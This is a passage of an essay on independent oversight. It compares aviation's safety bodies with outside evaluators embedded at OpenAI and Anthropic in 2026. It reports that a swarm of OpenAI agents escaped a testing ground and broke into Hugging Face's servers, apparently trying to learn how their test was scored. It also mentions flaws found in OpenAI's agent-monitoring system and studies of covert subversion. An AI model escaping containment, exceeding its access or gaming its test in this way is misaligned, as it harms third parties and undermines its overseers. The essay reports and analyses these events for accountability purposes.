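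Congress set up the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and moved it out under a 1974 law. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies, because the department's own rules and operations might have contributed to an accident.

The FAA can't cut the NTSB's budget or choose its members, but Congress funds both agencies. The president nominates the NTSB's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, although the law lets a president remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

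### A right to an answer

The NTSB can't make anyone follow its recommendations. But *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the transportation secretary to answer each one in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The secretary must give a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and reasons for whatever it refuses. The NTSB then has to publish the recommendation and the reply.

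Recipients of all kinds, including companies and states, have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. They probably vary so little because each is a running total.

The FAA's recent record is worse. In 2025, the NTSB closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptably resolved and six as unacceptably resolved. Another 60 were open at the end of the year with a response that the NTSB considered unacceptable. The 82% excludes open recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, a journalistic analysis of 25 years of data, found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations to the FAA had either ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. The NTSB decides what counts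 as acceptable, so none of these figures measures how often the FAA was right to refuse.

### The DC-10's cargo door

On June 12, 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew out over Windsor, Ontario. As air rushed out of the hold, the cabin floor above it partly collapsed and damaged the control cables. The crew landed in Detroit, and everyone survived. A baggage handler had been able to force the door's outside handle shut even though the latches had not fully closed.

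Within a month, the NTSB recommended a door whose handle could not close unless the latches had locked, and vents between the cabin and the hold so that the floor would not collapse if a door failed anyway.

The FAA's regional office had drafted an order that would have made repairs to the door compulsory. Instead, the FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, made an informal agreement with Jackson McGowen, who ran the Douglas division of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. The company would send airlines bulletins asking them to modify the door, and the FAA would not issue the order. The FAA also did not require the vents.

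Dan Applegate, an engineer at the fuselage subcontractor Convair, had also seen the danger. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, he warned his managers in a memo that more doors would come open and that he expected this to destroy an aircraft. The managers worried that Convair would have to pay for the changes and did not tell the FAA.

On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer's records listed the door as modified before delivery, but its workers had not finished the modification.

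A compulsory order might not have prevented the crash, since an inspector who trusted the factory's records could have missed the unfinished work. The vents would probably have helped more, because they did not depend on anyone closing or modifying the door correctly. After the crash, the FAA required changes to both the doors and the floors. In 1972 the FAA did not have to give a formal public explanation of why it had settled for bulletins, because the duty to reply to recommendations dates from the 1974 law.

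### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to its own engineers. Under a scheme that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them, and the FAA supervised the company's arrangements as a whole. Boeing had about 1,500 such representatives, and it paid them and controlled their careers. The FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

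Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this scheme. Its new MCAS software pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading could trigger it repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. Among its findings were these:

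- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the software and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing went on assuming that airline pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test and did not report it.
- In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure.
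- FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts.
- After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

The committee's Democratic majority produced the report. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was a sound system and that the FAA had followed its procedures. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

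The panel and the committee could both be right. The FAA probably does need the manufacturers' engineers, but following the procedures was not enough when those engineers had reason to fear that reporting a problem would hurt their careers. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a say in which engineers represent it and penalised managers who interfere with them, but Boeing still pays the engineers.

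Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification of the MAX, but they grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. China acted the day after the second crash and the European Union a day later, while the FAA waited until March 13. The European regulator then carried out its own test flights before letting the aircraft return to service.

The FAA's supervision of Boeing remained weak. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The NTSB mainly blamed Boeing, but named the FAA's ineffective inspections and audits as a contributing cause.

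### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a published route that passed close to the approach to runway 33. Its crew told the tower that they could see the jet and would stay clear of it, but they had not positively identified it. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress that one controller was directing both helicopters and airliners, up to 12 aircraft at once, although the tower had enough staff to split the job. When he told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, one of them was pressing the radio switch, and they missed that part of the message.

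The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) put the FAA's failures first. The FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to the runway's approach path, had failed to review it regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The report also faulted the helicopter crew, the tower and the Army, which had not made sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, where the helicopter should have been no higher than 200.

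Some of those recommendations came from the airport's controllers. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. One member remembered hearing that this was impossible because of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no record of the proposal or any reply. In 2022, the group proposed marking three danger spots on the helicopter chart, including the area where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's chart office left them off because it used the term "hotspot" only for places on the ground.

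The controllers had no right to the written, public answer that the NTSB can expect. They were also asking the FAA to correct itself, since it both runs the control towers and supervises their safety.

There was plenty of other evidence of danger near the airport:

| Source | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through airline programmes | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 |
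| Cockpit warnings telling pilots how to avoid another aircraft | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles, April 2023 to March 2025 |
| Radar data on helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | 5.6 cases a month of a helicopter within 500 feet of an arriving or departing airplane, 2018 to 2025 |
| Automated flight-tracking analysis | 390 cases a month of an airplane and a helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 |

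The last figure probably includes many encounters in which the pilots could see each other and were in no danger. The FAA had access to all these kinds of data, though only partial access to the pilots' reports and cockpit warnings. Its automated system also produced 874 reports of potentially risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. According to the NTSB, the reviewers judged cases subjectively and looked mostly at whether anyone had broken a rule.

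The NTSB assembled these figures only after the crash. It also had a small part in the route's history, because the FAA first published a helicopter chart for Washington in 1986 on the NTSB's recommendation. The NTSB disclosed this in a footnote. It had asked for a chart, not this particular route, but an investigator that makes recommendations can't be entirely neutral about their results. It also has an interest in showing that accidents happen when others ignore its advice.

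### After the collision

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. In March 2025, long before finishing its investigation, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever planes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. Three days later, the FAA went further and removed that part of the route from its charts.

The FAA has also changed its position on equipment that shows pilots the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB recommended the equipment for some air tours. The FAA replied in November 2024 that the existing rules were adequate. At a hearing after the Washington collision, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring the equipment much more widely. The FAA has begun using position data to look for other places where helicopters and airliners come too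 close to each other.

Progress on the rest has been slower. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report, 33 of them to the FAA. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, dated July 27, 2026, Homendy (2026) complained that the country was no closer to addressing many of the serious safety gaps. She credited Congress with historic steps, but it had left for its summer recess without acting on a final bill.

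The FAA closed the route quickly after 67 people died, but it had not acted on the controllers' similar proposal after a near miss. Separation let the NTSB publicly blame another federal agency, but did not give it the power to make that agency act or a routine way to find the danger before anyone died.

### Reports that NASA keeps from the FAA

Aviation also offers the strongest evidence against relying on adversarial oversight alone. Many dangerous mistakes cause no accident, and only the people who made them know about them. A pilot who misheard an instruction and almost hit a hill has good reason to keep quiet if the person she reports it to can suspend her licence.

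In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood when they could descend and flew into a hill near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. So that August the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. NASA does aviation research but has no power over anyone's licence.

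A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the person for details. They then remove anything that would identify the person and return the part of the form with the person's name on it. They can add the anonymous version to a public database. If the danger looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

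The FAA also may not use the reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for anyone who reported the event within ten days. This doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found breaking the rules in the previous five years.

People have sent in more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The FAA pays for the system, so it isn't independent by the test of separate funding. Pilots trust it because NASA controls the names and soon returns them to the reporters. After that, even an FAA administrator who wanted to punish reporters could not get their names from NASA.

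The number of these reports doesn't reliably show how often something happens, because people choose whether to report and some do it mainly for the protection. Pilots may also not realise how close another aircraft came. But the reports can reveal a danger early. One from July 2015 described a near miss between a helicopter and an airliner circling to land on runway 33 at Washington, almost the same situation that led to the collision nine and a half years later. NASA can pass on such a warning but has no authority to change helicopter routes.

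### A safety team that includes Boeing

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings together the FAA, NASA, airlines, aircraft makers, and pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions. Since the late 1990s, its members have studied accidents together, agreed on the changes that would prevent the most deaths, and voluntarily adopted many of them. According to the team and the FAA, the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

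It is hard to say how much of this the team caused, because there was no comparison group, fatal crashes are so rare that the percentage depends heavily on the years chosen, and aircraft and warning equipment were improving anyway. But the team promoted some of that equipment, and sharing so much information very likely helped. Between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and the Washington collision, the larger American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without an accident that killed more than one person. Rivalry alone is unlikely to explain that record.

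Cooperation worked partly because all the members wanted to prevent crashes. When one airline has a crash, every airline can lose customers, and a pilots' union wants to keep its pilots alive. The team was less useful when a member had something to hide. Boeing belonged to it while developing the 737 MAX and still kept important facts about the new software from the FAA.

### Separation for trust and separation for rivalry

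The NTSB is separate from the FAA so that it can criticise the agency, while NASA's reporting system is separate so that people can admit to mistakes without the FAA learning who made them. NASA has no particular motive to find fault with the FAA. If it did, it would probably run the system less well, because pilots might expect it to use their reports in a dispute with the FAA.

Even the NTSB depends on some cooperation. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best, but excludes them from its analysis of the cause. The law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from being candid.

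Rival overseers are suited to checking claims that somebody profits from making. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, but its own files contained evidence against this. To find that evidence, an examiner would have needed the right to see the files and a reason to look. Confidential reporting is suited to honest mistakes and near misses, which may leave no record unless the person involved reports them.

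An AI company would need both a confidential way for staff to report mistakes and an outside examiner who would gain by proving the company's claims wrong. An engineer who discovers that he ran a safety test with the wrong settings is in much the same position as a pilot who has made a mistake, and he is most likely to tell someone who can't fire or fine him. The examiner would check the company's claim that its model passed the test. One body would struggle to do both jobs, since few engineers would confide in the examiner.

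Someone also has to act on what people report. PSA, the airline that operated the jet in the Washington collision, reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's radar data on close encounters. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and list them all in a public database. Radar records these encounters whether or not pilots report them, so the FAA could publish the data without discouraging pilots from reporting. Unions, journalists and local residents could then ask why a dangerous route was still open.

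## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies choose whether to admit outside evaluators and negotiate the terms, whereas Congress created aviation's separate investigator by law. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, let small teams of outside evaluators work in their offices and read internal records. These arrangements are an early test of whether such evaluators can contradict a company that is free to turn them away.

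### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026).

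OpenAI investigated the break-in and also let in three outsiders. Two came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, and one came from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their accounts on August 26.

OpenAI had its own records and could question its staff at any time. The outside evaluators had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

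The accounts agreed on the scale of the attack, which Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives as about 700 of some 1,200 agents. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying to understand how their test was scored more than to steal the answers. The agreement on scale is weaker evidence than it looks, because the outsiders depended on OpenAI for most of what they read. If OpenAI's records had left something out, both investigations would probably have missed it. Hugging Face's server logs would be a better check, since OpenAI didn't maintain them.

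METR says in *Featured Research*, a list on its website, that it doesn't accept compensation for such evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credit for running their models). Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, it therefore had no fee to lose by reporting bad news, but it could still lose its access.

In a second exercise, from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

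OpenAI received the full 61-page report on this exercise, and the public got a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose any redactions on their own, so readers could not tell whether anything was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

### Promises and conditions in September

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that day to do the same and to give evaluators employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

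Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five minimum conditions:

- Independence. An AI company may not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it. No payment may depend on the findings, and the evaluator has full editorial control.
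- Several evaluators. Companies bring in more than one organisation, with different viewpoints and expertise, and encourage them to say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
- Transparency. Evaluators can describe their methods, their access and the terms of their work, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to make redactions, and may use them only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
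- Protection from retaliation. Evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions are safe from vindictive lawsuits and can count on keeping their funding.
- Access. Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one to one.

The second and fourth conditions come closest to Madison's design. Several evaluators who are free to disagree in public can check one another, and secure funding makes it safer for them to do so. But the letter asks companies only to allow disagreement, not to give evaluators a reason to look for it. Its signatories also had some interest in the outcome. Staff of METR and of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that tests AI models, signed in a personal capacity, and both organisations later agreed to embed people at OpenAI.

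OpenAI soon published its own ideas about outside assessment. They cover four areas to test and seven principles, one of which gives companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, September 22). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company misjudged a risk, because it then mostly gives the company time to prepare its reply.

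At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent assessments.

Negotiations over the actual contracts were more contentious. In the second week of October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A follow-up carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, says that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. It also says the two sides kept getting stuck because the information a company most wants to keep secret, such as how it trains a model, may be just what an evaluator needs to judge the model's risks.

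### What the contracts allow

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. It is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the risk report that Anthropic published in August.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
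- In the top tier, evaluators have similar rights to publish and something close to an employee's access. METR is the only member so far, with six of its staff working at Anthropic.

Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. A six-person team from Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception. Goodfire, a research lab that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug models during training.

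Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's and OpenAI's announcements at length. A dash in the table marks a term that remains unclear.

| Agreement | Access | Who sets the scope | Redaction right | Use of staff interviews | Duration | Payment | Right to describe limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
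| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Broad remit over risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined categories only | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | — | None accepted | Yes, and METR can dispute redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Four agreed claims about subversion | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Staff whom OpenAI approves; publication needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | Four months | — | Yes |
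| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Help for OpenAI's researchers comes first | — | — | — | — | — |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of one model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data | METR, within one training run and agreed access | — | — | — | None accepted | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI rules on requests for more | Intellectual property and other non-public information | — | Six weeks from early December | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment | Yes, including refused requests |

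UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its top tier to the permanent examiners that bank regulators station in the largest banks. METR can publish what it finds, while American bank supervisors keep their ratings confidential. But a bank can't pick its examiners from a list of willing nonprofits or tell them to leave, and the examiners can order the bank to change.

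OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's work will be narrower than it proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Mother Jones found. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four can read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work (NPR, reposted as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

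Apollo's terms do not allow OpenAI to redact evidence because it looks bad, though some critics have suggested that OpenAI can do so. OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence that supports an unfavourable conclusion. Apollo must then state the conclusion without that evidence, but it can explain how much the redaction weakens its case, so readers will know when they are relying on Apollo's word.

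The rule on interviews may matter more. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safety test was cut short, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since engineers can be mistaken and gossip is poor evidence. But it gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can publish the kind of information that people tend not to write down.

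Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which may well be the most capable ones OpenAI has. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to the committee. The committee could act on a serious finding about an internal model, but the public would not know what the finding was.

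### METR's finding about Anthropic

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the development of its next models. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

METR worked on the question from August 12 to October 29. According to the report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test results for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

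METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

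METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the increase in Anthropic's pace. It attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic has doubled its pace and the 80% estimate is right, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

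In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, AI may later automate more of the research and speed it up further. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress within the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

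Inside access raised METR's figure above the 1.7 times that Anthropic had already published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR could include newer models that Anthropic had not released. An evaluator who could test only the released models would have had a much weaker case that progress had sped up at all.

METR also contradicted the company. It read the public version of Anthropic's August risk report and the private version, which public readers could not see, and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

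METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the part of an earlier risk report that dealt with automated research and judged the conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording of the questions and Anthropic's interpretation of the answers. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access that summer and autumn, which counts against the suspicion that companies admit only friendly evaluators.

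### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The agreement for this project let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

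Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. He also said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that many matched his own.

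This defence is plausible, because instructions for faster AI research would help competitors, some of whom may be less careful. But commercial and safety reasons would justify the same redactions, so nobody outside can tell how much each contributed. Ngo described this difficulty with stated motives in general, and here it affects evidence that the public would need to check an evaluator.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic disliked the finding. METR's report was awkward for Amodei because it appeared less than two months after he had called for a slower pace. But it also appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have been pleased to hear that the company's models were improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish this conclusion therefore doesn't show how it would treat one that could only harm the company.

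The November report didn't test the terms Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. McCandlish said the project had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. The October terms let Anthropic redact customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. These categories don't obviously cover an analysis of why research has sped up. If METR's next report on the subject is as heavily redacted as the November one, that would show the categories are much wider than they sound.

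Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the project as her colleagues' work, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. An overseer can usefully test Cotra's claim because it concerns a published rule and a measurable quantity, but other people will struggle to settle any disagreement while most of the evidence is secret.

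### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), a spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and the allegations included sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

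The three then published a letter to OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies. They feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made employees less willing to disagree openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in after the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was part of his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

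OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found clear violations of policy and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said the company would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI did not say what the three had disclosed, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private.

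Both accounts could be largely true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and the company can enforce that rule partly because it is irritated by what the evaluator learned. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it is not a neutral witness. Outsiders can't judge the case without the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they probably affect later evaluations. OpenAI employees have seen a colleague lose his job, by his own account, over how he talked to an outside evaluator. Those who have heard only that much may say as little as possible to evaluators. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, announced five weeks after the statement, gives them another reason for caution. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI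 says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but that doesn't help an employee who wants to talk without the company knowing.

Aviation's reporting system deals with the same fear by having NASA remove the names and return them to the people who reported. The evaluators at OpenAI have no similar arrangement. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for candid conversations with staff, but its condition on retaliation protects the evaluators and doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. That is a better starting point, but employees who criticise the company must still trust it not to retaliate.

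### Whether the evaluators check one another

So far, the evaluators mostly check the companies rather than each other. OpenAI's four assessors each have a different job, so most questions get only one assessor's attention. Their work overlaps in places. Apollo will examine whether monitoring would reveal a model's plans to subvert its developers, and METR hopes to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Apollo will also see the kind of test results that Transluce is meant to judge. If Transluce found those tests unreliable after Apollo had relied on them, it would in effect have corrected Apollo.

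Any check Transluce provided on the other assessors would be accidental, though, because its published terms don't ask it to examine their work and it gains nothing obvious by finding their mistakes. The assessors also see different evidence under different contracts, so two of them may disagree only because one saw more. At Anthropic, only METR has the top tier of access. SecureBio has less access, covers a different subject and can't publish without permission, so it could hardly challenge METR.

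Another weakness is that METR does so much of the evaluation. It examined the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's monitoring with Redwood, assessed Anthropic's research, has staff embedded at Anthropic and is due to look at OpenAI's largest training run. A blind spot in its methods could therefore affect what the public learns about both companies. METR seems capable and candid about its limits, but relying on it this heavily is close to relying on the single neutral auditor that Madison and Bagg distrusted. Some of the evaluators may also share donors.

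The companies also choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this casts doubt on the evaluators' independence. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate when factories could no longer choose them, but the same reform also changed who paid them. METR and Transluce refuse payment, but the companies still choose whether to work with them. OpenAI can reject individual members of Transluce's team, officially for reasons of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company that dislikes one evaluator's approach can also sign with another, much as a bank could show its mortgage securities to several rating agencies and hire the most generous.

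An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for future access has some reason to soften its current review. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review, and Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a fuller assessment. Neither arrangement is improper, and starting small is sensible when both sides are learning. Anthropic's treatment of METR after METR's critical review in May is encouraging, but it is only one case.

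Goodfire is the least like an overseer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a lab that helps a company fix its models is badly placed to tell the public they are still unsafe.

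Anthropic has held talks with Hugging Face, which would have a more personal reason to be a thorough evaluator because AI agents have attacked its servers. Those agents belonged to OpenAI, however, so Hugging Face would have an even stronger reason to examine OpenAI.

Bodies that the companies didn't choose may end up providing the rivalry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Japan's parliamentary commission needed that kind of legal authority to learn that power companies had helped write the case for leaving a safety rule unchanged. A court or a congressional committee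 could also obtain records that the evaluators never saw and compare them with what the evaluators published.

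## Who pays the overseers of AI

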